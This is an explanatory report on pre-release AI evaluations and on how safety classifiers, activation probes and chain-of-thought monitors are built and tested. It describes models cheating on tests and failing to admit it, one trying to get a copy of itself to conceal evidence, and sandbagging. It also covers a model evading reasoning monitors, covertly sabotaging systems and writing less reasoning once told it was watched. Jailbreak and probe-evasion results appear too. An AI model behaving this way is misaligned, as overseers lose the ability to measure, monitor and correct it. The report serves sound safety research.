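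Access to the chain of thought varies more. Some evaluators see all of it, while others see a summary or nothing. OpenAI says that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long hacking runs during AISI's tests of Astra. Apollo never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that publish weights. Evaluators don't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. A few labs have begun to offer some evaluators access close to an employee's.

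### Tasks and elicitation

The simplest tests are sets of questions. SecureBio has written 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, each with four to ten statements. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who tried the questions averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 55.78% when OpenAI ran the test on it.

Evaluators set practical exercises for models that act on computers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's suite of 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each, the model must find and exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text called a flag. These tasks test skills separately, but a real attack combines many of them.

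AISI therefore also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

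AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement could be partly luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range that no model had completed before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

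Once the evaluator has chosen the tasks, it tries to get the model to perform as well as it can on them. This work, called elicitation, includes finding prompts that work well, giving the model suitable tools, and deciding how much it may read and write before it has to stop. The software that connects the model to its tools and keeps it working through many steps is called a scaffold. An evaluator with enough access can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, either to stop it from refusing the task or to make it better at it.

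### Scoring, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different results from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on a task that the model would complete half the time.

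The calculation assumes that a model succeeds less often as tasks get longer. In simplified form, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR looks for the values of *h* and *k* that best fit the model's successes and failures. If the model fails many of the long tasks, they show fairly well where the halfway point is. If it completes nearly all of them, the halfway point lies beyond the longest task, and a few results can move the estimate a long way.

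GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
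| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given; far outside the test's reliable range |

None of the three ways to score a run in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

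METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. For comparison, its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but because the independent test failed, METR had to rely partly on the company's own numbers.

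METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model had misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. This assumes that a model with worse aims would act just as openly. METR acknowledged that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to hide it. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR said that traditional pre-release tests can't settle whether a model is hiding misbehavior, because that takes deep access to the lab's internal systems.

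More than one evaluator has found models cheating, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in every model that AISI checked. In AISI's hacking tests, models cheated in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4, 67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, and AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

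AISI has an AI model read the full record of each run to look for cheating. AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the tested model whether it cheated doesn't work well, because models often failed to admit it and said that their actions were wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI's staff also read transcripts before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated a published result.

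Refusals cause a similar scoring problem. In a test of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But many of its failures were refusals, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper limit, the score rose to 90%. The lower score suggests that the model lacks this knowledge, but it may have the knowledge and decline to use it.

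### Review and publication

A lab often reviews the evaluator's report before it comes out. METR did the Sol evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says there was an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and that it did not change any conclusion because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

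Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites. Other results appear only in a system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model, and the lab may say little there about how the evaluator got them. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now". Some evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which they disclose test conditions and any conflicts of interest.

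### Weak elicitation

An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by getting the model to demonstrate it once. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a better prompt or more time might have changed the result. For this reason, OpenAI describes its own capability results and those of its outside partners as a lower bound.

AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish it. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. Within weeks, the newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so the first result was not a limit on Mythos Preview's ability.

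Test results also depend on how much text a model may process. AISI allowed each attempt on its ranges up to 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

Evaluators respond by raising the limits, asking for versions without safeguards and testing several scaffolds. AISI has also published a protocol for elicitation experiments. None of this fully rules out sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten ways to detect it. Sandbagging is a bigger worry if the model detects that it is being tested.

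### Evaluation awareness

Apollo searched Astra's chain of thought for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It found them in 41.1% of samples at extra-high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort was 27.7%. Given Astra's rates and the short time Apollo had, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

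These percentages include only the cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true figures may be higher. A model that mentions a possible test does not necessarily change its behaviour as a result.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. In AISI's supply-chain simulation, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think the targets were fake, the results would be a much weaker guide to what it would do in reality. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. It points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other labs had wrongly claimed that parts of their surroundings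 were simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and took some steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

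OpenAI has tried to get around this by building tests from real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI ran the same tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and had its misalignment monitor rate both sets of results. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times.

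Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Astra's rate is far lower than the one Apollo found, though the two tests differ in many ways. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so its better results don't seem to come only from runs where it openly suspected a test. OpenAI also asked an AI judge to tell the simulated endings from the real ones. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

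This method looks more promising than trying to make an invented scenario convincing. But it requires many private conversations, so an outside evaluator can use it only if the lab shares them or runs the test itself.

### Short test windows

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that the usual notice of 10 to 14 days is too short and that he expects this to get worse.

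Apollo had three days with Astra, and could test at high volume with a visible chain of thought on only two of them. AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests of how easily monitors could follow the model when it acted as an agent. Short deadlines make the other problems worse, because elicitation takes trial and error and people need time to check transcripts for cheating. AISI says that verification already delays its results, and that pressure to keep pace with faster releases may make it hard to verify them properly.

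Evaluators can save some time by preparing tests in advance and automating part of the analysis. AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops testing where an estimate is already precise and continues where it is still uncertain. Evaluators can also keep testing after release, but by then the lab has already decided to release the model. A longer testing period just before release would not solve every problem either. A January 2025 post listed in METR's *Updates* argues that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only the lab is using it.

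### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this happening with AISI's narrow hacking tasks. AISI uses these tasks to estimate an 80% time horizon, calculated in much the same way as METR's but with a higher required success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted.

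AISI cannot say how much better Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the token limit. The estimates for both models therefore have very wide upper error bars.

AISI had set that limit low, at 2.5 million tokens, so that it could compare models over time. Without it, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. But the limit also makes the test worse at showing what a model can do, so someone who read only the time horizon would underestimate the danger.

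The difficulty is partly that few long tasks have human completion times. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest. To time another task that long, a skilled person would have to spend at least a working day on each attempt, and a reliable average takes several attempts.

Labs and evaluators keep replacing old tests. OpenAI is retiring two of its three tests for advanced biological design and has added three new ones. It has also dropped some older tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models get almost perfect scores on them. AISI is building harder ranges. New tests show differences between models again, but they make it harder to compare a new model with one from a year earlier, unless someone runs the old model on the new test.

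### From the test to real use

AISI's cyber ranges are easier targets than many real networks. Nobody is defending them, they lack security tools that companies often have, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

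Epoch AI, a research group, reports that some sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests but whose release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument against predicting disaster from a test score alone. It is weaker as evidence that the models lack the ability to cause one, because GPT-5.5 was released with safeguards and attackers may need time to learn how to use a new tool.

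In biology, researchers have compared test scores with what people can do in a laboratory. AISI found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, with 153 novices, of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus.

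In the group with AI, 5.2% (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the other group. The difference is far too small to show that AI made them worse. The trial suggests that knowing the right answer was not the main obstacle, or that the novices couldn't get the answer they needed from the model. But so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

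The trial also used models from mid-2025. Later models may give better help, and people have had more practice using them, so the result does not show that a 2026 model would be equally unhelpful. A trial like this takes months to organise, run and analyse, and labs have usually released a more capable model by the time it is finished. Evaluators can run question sets on new models as they come out, but the results are weaker evidence about real use.

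Evaluators are trying to make their tests more realistic. AISI plans to use cyber ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to attacks, and to track how well AI models find weaknesses in real systems. Realistic hacking tests are also riskier, and in 2026 several reached systems outside the test. CyberScoop reported that after some of those incidents, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing.

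## How classifiers and monitors are built and tested

Labs run controlled tests on their monitors as well as on their models. They can measure a monitor's recall and false-positive rate on labelled cases, or pay people to try to get past it (red-teaming). Labelled cases give exact error rates. Unlike these cases, red-teamers adapt to the monitor as real attackers would, but a lab can pay for only a limited number of hours of their work.

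### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier learns from labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses a language model to write these examples. The researchers start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

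A model without refusal training then writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They also have a model invent new attacks. They add harmless requests from contractors so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat every scientific question as a threat. Then they train a language model on the whole collection.

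If a new danger appears, the lab can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones. But the classifier's training examples cover only the dangers and disguises that the researchers thought of or their models generated.

The 2025 system had an input classifier, which labeled the user's request, and an output classifier, which scored the answer while the model was still writing it. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. Because the classifier didn't need the complete text, users could watch the answer appear as usual instead of waiting for it to finish.

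During training, the researchers know whether each complete answer is harmful, but the classifier has to judge from the beginning of it. They compare its estimate at every token with the label for the whole answer. In the version that worked better, the estimate after token *t* is the highest one so far:

*p*ₜ = max σ(*z*ₛ) over all *s* ≤ *t*

where *z*ₛ is the classifier's raw score after token *s* and σ turns it into a probability. This matches real use, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

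The cut-off also has to work quickly. In one round of red-teaming, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have beaten the system until Anthropic found that the fault was responsible.

### Attacks on the 2025 system

Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. It reasoned that an amateur trying to make a weapon would gain little from one answer, because they would need help with many steps and could not tell wrong answers from right ones.

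In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power for everyday use.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated automatically. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that was about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

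Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public challenge. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

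The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer had enough detail, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could fix weaknesses as people found them. But participants spent only about 11 hours each on average, and a determined group could spend far more.

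### The 2026 system

Later red-teaming showed that the input and output classifiers, because they worked separately, could miss harmful exchanges in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. The attacks did make the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, note that such a wide range suggests attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

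Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It took 50% more computing power than the old pair, so they looked for ways to run it less often. In the next version, a smaller classifier checked everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the final version, an activation probe does the first check, and a classifier examines only the traffic that the probe flags, about 5.5% of the total. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight.

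The table compares these systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts | Relative computing cost | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
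| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the old system's rate, their 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks. If the new system were no better, they would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that the attempts were independent. But one person's attempts build on each other, and Anthropic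 changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system or for the version with two classifiers. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find one for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The result for the final system is therefore only weak evidence that it would hold against a similar team.

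Anthropic says the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, with the lower figure measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But by the time of the 2026 comparison, a system of the old design refused only 0.073% of live requests, so most of the fall probably came from better training and settings, not the new design.

### Activation probes

A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the activations from one or more of the model's layers, multiplies each by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

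*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights, *b* a constant, and *p* the estimated probability of harm. Developers find **w** and *b* by training on labelled examples.

The probe adds very little computation because the model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, or about 21,000 times as many.

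A harmful conversation can begin identically to a harmless one, which complicates training a probe to work during an answer. If the training treated every token of the harmful conversation as harmful, the probe would learn to give the innocent opening a 50% score. Anthropic therefore gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd token does not set off an alarm.

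*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people defending computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

The researchers' main problem was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker could hide a harmful request in the middle of ordinary code. Averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt makes such a request hard to detect, because 500 harmful tokens are less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. In tests, an averaging probe missed 99% of these attacks. A probe could instead use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, but a prompt that long will usually contain some harmless text that also scores highly. One probe that worked this way caught every long attack but also flagged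 44% of the harmless long prompts.

The probe the researchers chose for further tests takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Training an existing type of probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

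| Test cases | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
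| Attacks disguised by another AI model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

DeepMind's chosen probe did as well as a full language model on plain attacks and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It did much worse on attacks that developed over several turns or that another model had disguised, missing more than 40% of the disguised ones. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because an attacker can't easily control a model's activations. DeepMind's results suggest that this advantage isn't general, although its probe has a different design and covers a different subject. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

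DeepMind also combined the probe with Gemini. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and uses Gemini to judge only the cases in between. Using Gemini in 8% of cases produced fewer errors, on the researchers' weighted measure, than using either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes to detect cyberattacks into its public Gemini services.

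Both labs run the less compute-intensive check first, partly to save compute. If a probe passes on 5.5% of 10 million sessions, the larger classifier has to examine only 550,000 of them. The first check can also be oversensitive without annoying users, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. But a harmful session that the first check misses never reaches the better classifier, so the lab has to set the first threshold low.

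### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if what it is looking for is rare. Suppose that a lab handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and that its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful sessions, and
- 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

One alert in 106 is genuine. If staff spent five minutes on each alert, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours.

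Raising recall to 100% would add only five genuine alerts, while cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would remove 9,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues also put reducing false alarms ahead of catching more attacks when they chose their threshold, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. Even so, their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests, which would mean 70,000 false alarms in 10 million such sessions. If people are going to review the alerts, a second monitor needs to filter them first.

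Suppose the lab now sends every flagged session to a second monitor, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the two monitors err independently, the second one keeps

- 95 × 0.95 ≈ 90 harmful sessions, and
- 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 harmless ones.

Almost half of the alerts are now genuine, and staff could review them in about 16 hours. In exchange, the lab misses ten harmful sessions instead of five.

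Independence means that the second monitor is no more likely to make a mistake on a session because the first one did. This is often unrealistic because the 10,000 harmless sessions that reach the second monitor are unusual. They might come from security engineers and virology students, whose questions are likely to trigger almost any monitor. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 30% of them instead of 1%, 3,000 false alarms would remain.

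The effect of overlapping errors depends on whether the lab acts only when both monitors flag a session or when either does. The table uses the same error rates and assumes that both monitors check every session.

| When the lab acts | Independent errors | Errors that overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag the session | 90 hits, 100 false alarms | 95 hits, 10,000 false alarms |
| Either monitor flags the session | Nearly 100 hits, 110,000 false alarms | 95 hits, 100,000 false alarms |

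If two monitors make exactly the same errors, the second removes no false alarms when both must flag a request, and catches nothing the first misses when one flag is enough. Attackers will look for requests that get past both monitors, so errors that look independent on ordinary traffic may not be independent under attack.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. The probe's scores had less in common with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores had with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is a good reason to use monitors that work in different ways, but it shows only that their errors overlap less, not that the errors are independent.

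How many false alarms a lab can accept depends on what it does after a flag. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, the system would refuse about 5,000 of 10 million requests. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes, but each mistake would deny a user only one answer. Suspending 5,000 accounts or investigating 5,000 people on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

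### Reading a model's reasoning

The classifiers described so far look for dangerous content. Detecting a model that is misbehaving of its own accord is harder, because the same action can be innocent or not depending on the reason for it. For instance, a wrong answer may be an honest mistake or deliberate underperformance, and the chain of thought can show which.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers tested the effect of penalising a model for reasoning about misbehaviour. They trained the model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, and used another model to check its chain of thought for plans to cheat. When they penalised such reasoning, the model learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought and often went on cheating, so the monitor became less useful. A lab that wants to rely on the chain of thought for monitoring therefore has a strong reason not to train against what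 it finds there.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity. The position paper was written by people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and METR, among others, so researchers across the labs agreed early on that this monitoring was valuable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, mentions that labs could lose the opportunity by changing what they reward in training or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

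The case for trusting the chain of thought is strongest on difficult tasks. Prior work that the DeepMind paper cites found that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard enough task. On an easier task, it can write something misleading, or nothing at all, and still succeed, so a monitor can rely less on the chain of thought.

A lab can also damage the chain of thought by accident. If the program that scores a model's work during training receives both the reasoning and the result, it may reward reasoning that merely looks good. Rewarding only the final answer might have a similar but weaker effect, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer. An outsider would need access to the training code and records to check whether this had happened.

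### Measuring monitorability

DeepMind's method scores a model's reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). Another language model assigns both scores using a fixed prompt, which makes the method practical to repeat for every new model. Models at the time scored highly. But a model can give clear and complete reasoning that isn't the real reason for its answer, so these scores are only a rough guide to what a monitor would catch.

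OpenAI tests the monitor more directly. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers plant a hint and ask whether the hint influenced the first model's answer. In others, they ask which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding task. They check the monitor's answers against the known facts. The score combines recall with the share of cases without the behavior in question that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging everything.

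OpenAI runs these tests with three kinds of monitor: one that sees only the chain of thought, one that sees only actions and final answers, and one that sees everything. Monitors that see the chain of thought generally do considerably better than those limited to actions, and they improve as the model writes more.

To base its safety argument on monitoring a model's written reasoning, a lab would need more than a monitor that scores well. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that the lab would also have to find out which dangerous things the model can do without written reasoning, and show that these could not lead to a catastrophe.

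### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. At most lengths of reasoning, both the monitor that saw only the chain of thought and the monitor that saw everything did worse with Astra. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap closed. The gap remained in a few tests, including one with health questions. In that test, a patient's opinion in the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

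The monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra was worse at concealment. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document, and Astra was no less willing to hide them but did so more clumsily.

OpenAI and AISI also measured abilities that would help a model to evade monitoring.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
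| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| 50% time horizon for maths without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the chain of thought, after instructions to avoid detection (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The first two tests used harmless instructions, such as writing only in lower case. These tests matter because a model that can change its written reasoning on request might also be able to leave a plan out of it. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. In its chain of thought, Astra described a quiet room with a mug on a desk, but it still answered correctly.

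AISI warned that its maths result might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training data. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor, but OpenAI did, and the results depended heavily on what information the monitor had.

In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Some attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

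In another experiment, Astra had to secretly sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems while doing ordinary programming work. It often evaded the monitor that read only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor with the full record caught almost all of the sabotage, but OpenAI's production monitoring, which has to limit false alarms, sometimes rated the sabotage below the highest level of urgency.

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect because it involves no suspicious action. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of this in either model. On coding tasks, it caught 2.1% of cases when Astra was trying to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

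OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them in secret during a programming task. The monitor with access to everything detected this every time. Astra apparently cannot yet disguise long reasoning as something else, which supports the original argument for monitoring the chain of thought on difficult tasks. But if AISI's maths result is right, Astra can do much more than its predecessor without writing anything down, so the argument now applies to fewer tasks.

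OpenAI notes that it obtained most of these results by telling the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. The experiments mainly show what Astra can do rather than what it is inclined to do. The decoy experiment is a partial exception. OpenAI ordered the attack, but knowing about the monitor was enough to make Astra write down less of its reasoning.

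OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning grew so much during reinforcement learning. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture were not responsible. It found that the change correlated with the model's improved ability to work without written reasoning. If that improvement is the cause, keeping the chain of thought out of training will not be enough to preserve it.

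The decline seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 position paper who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that the method "has no good substitute now", according to the technology news site The Stack.

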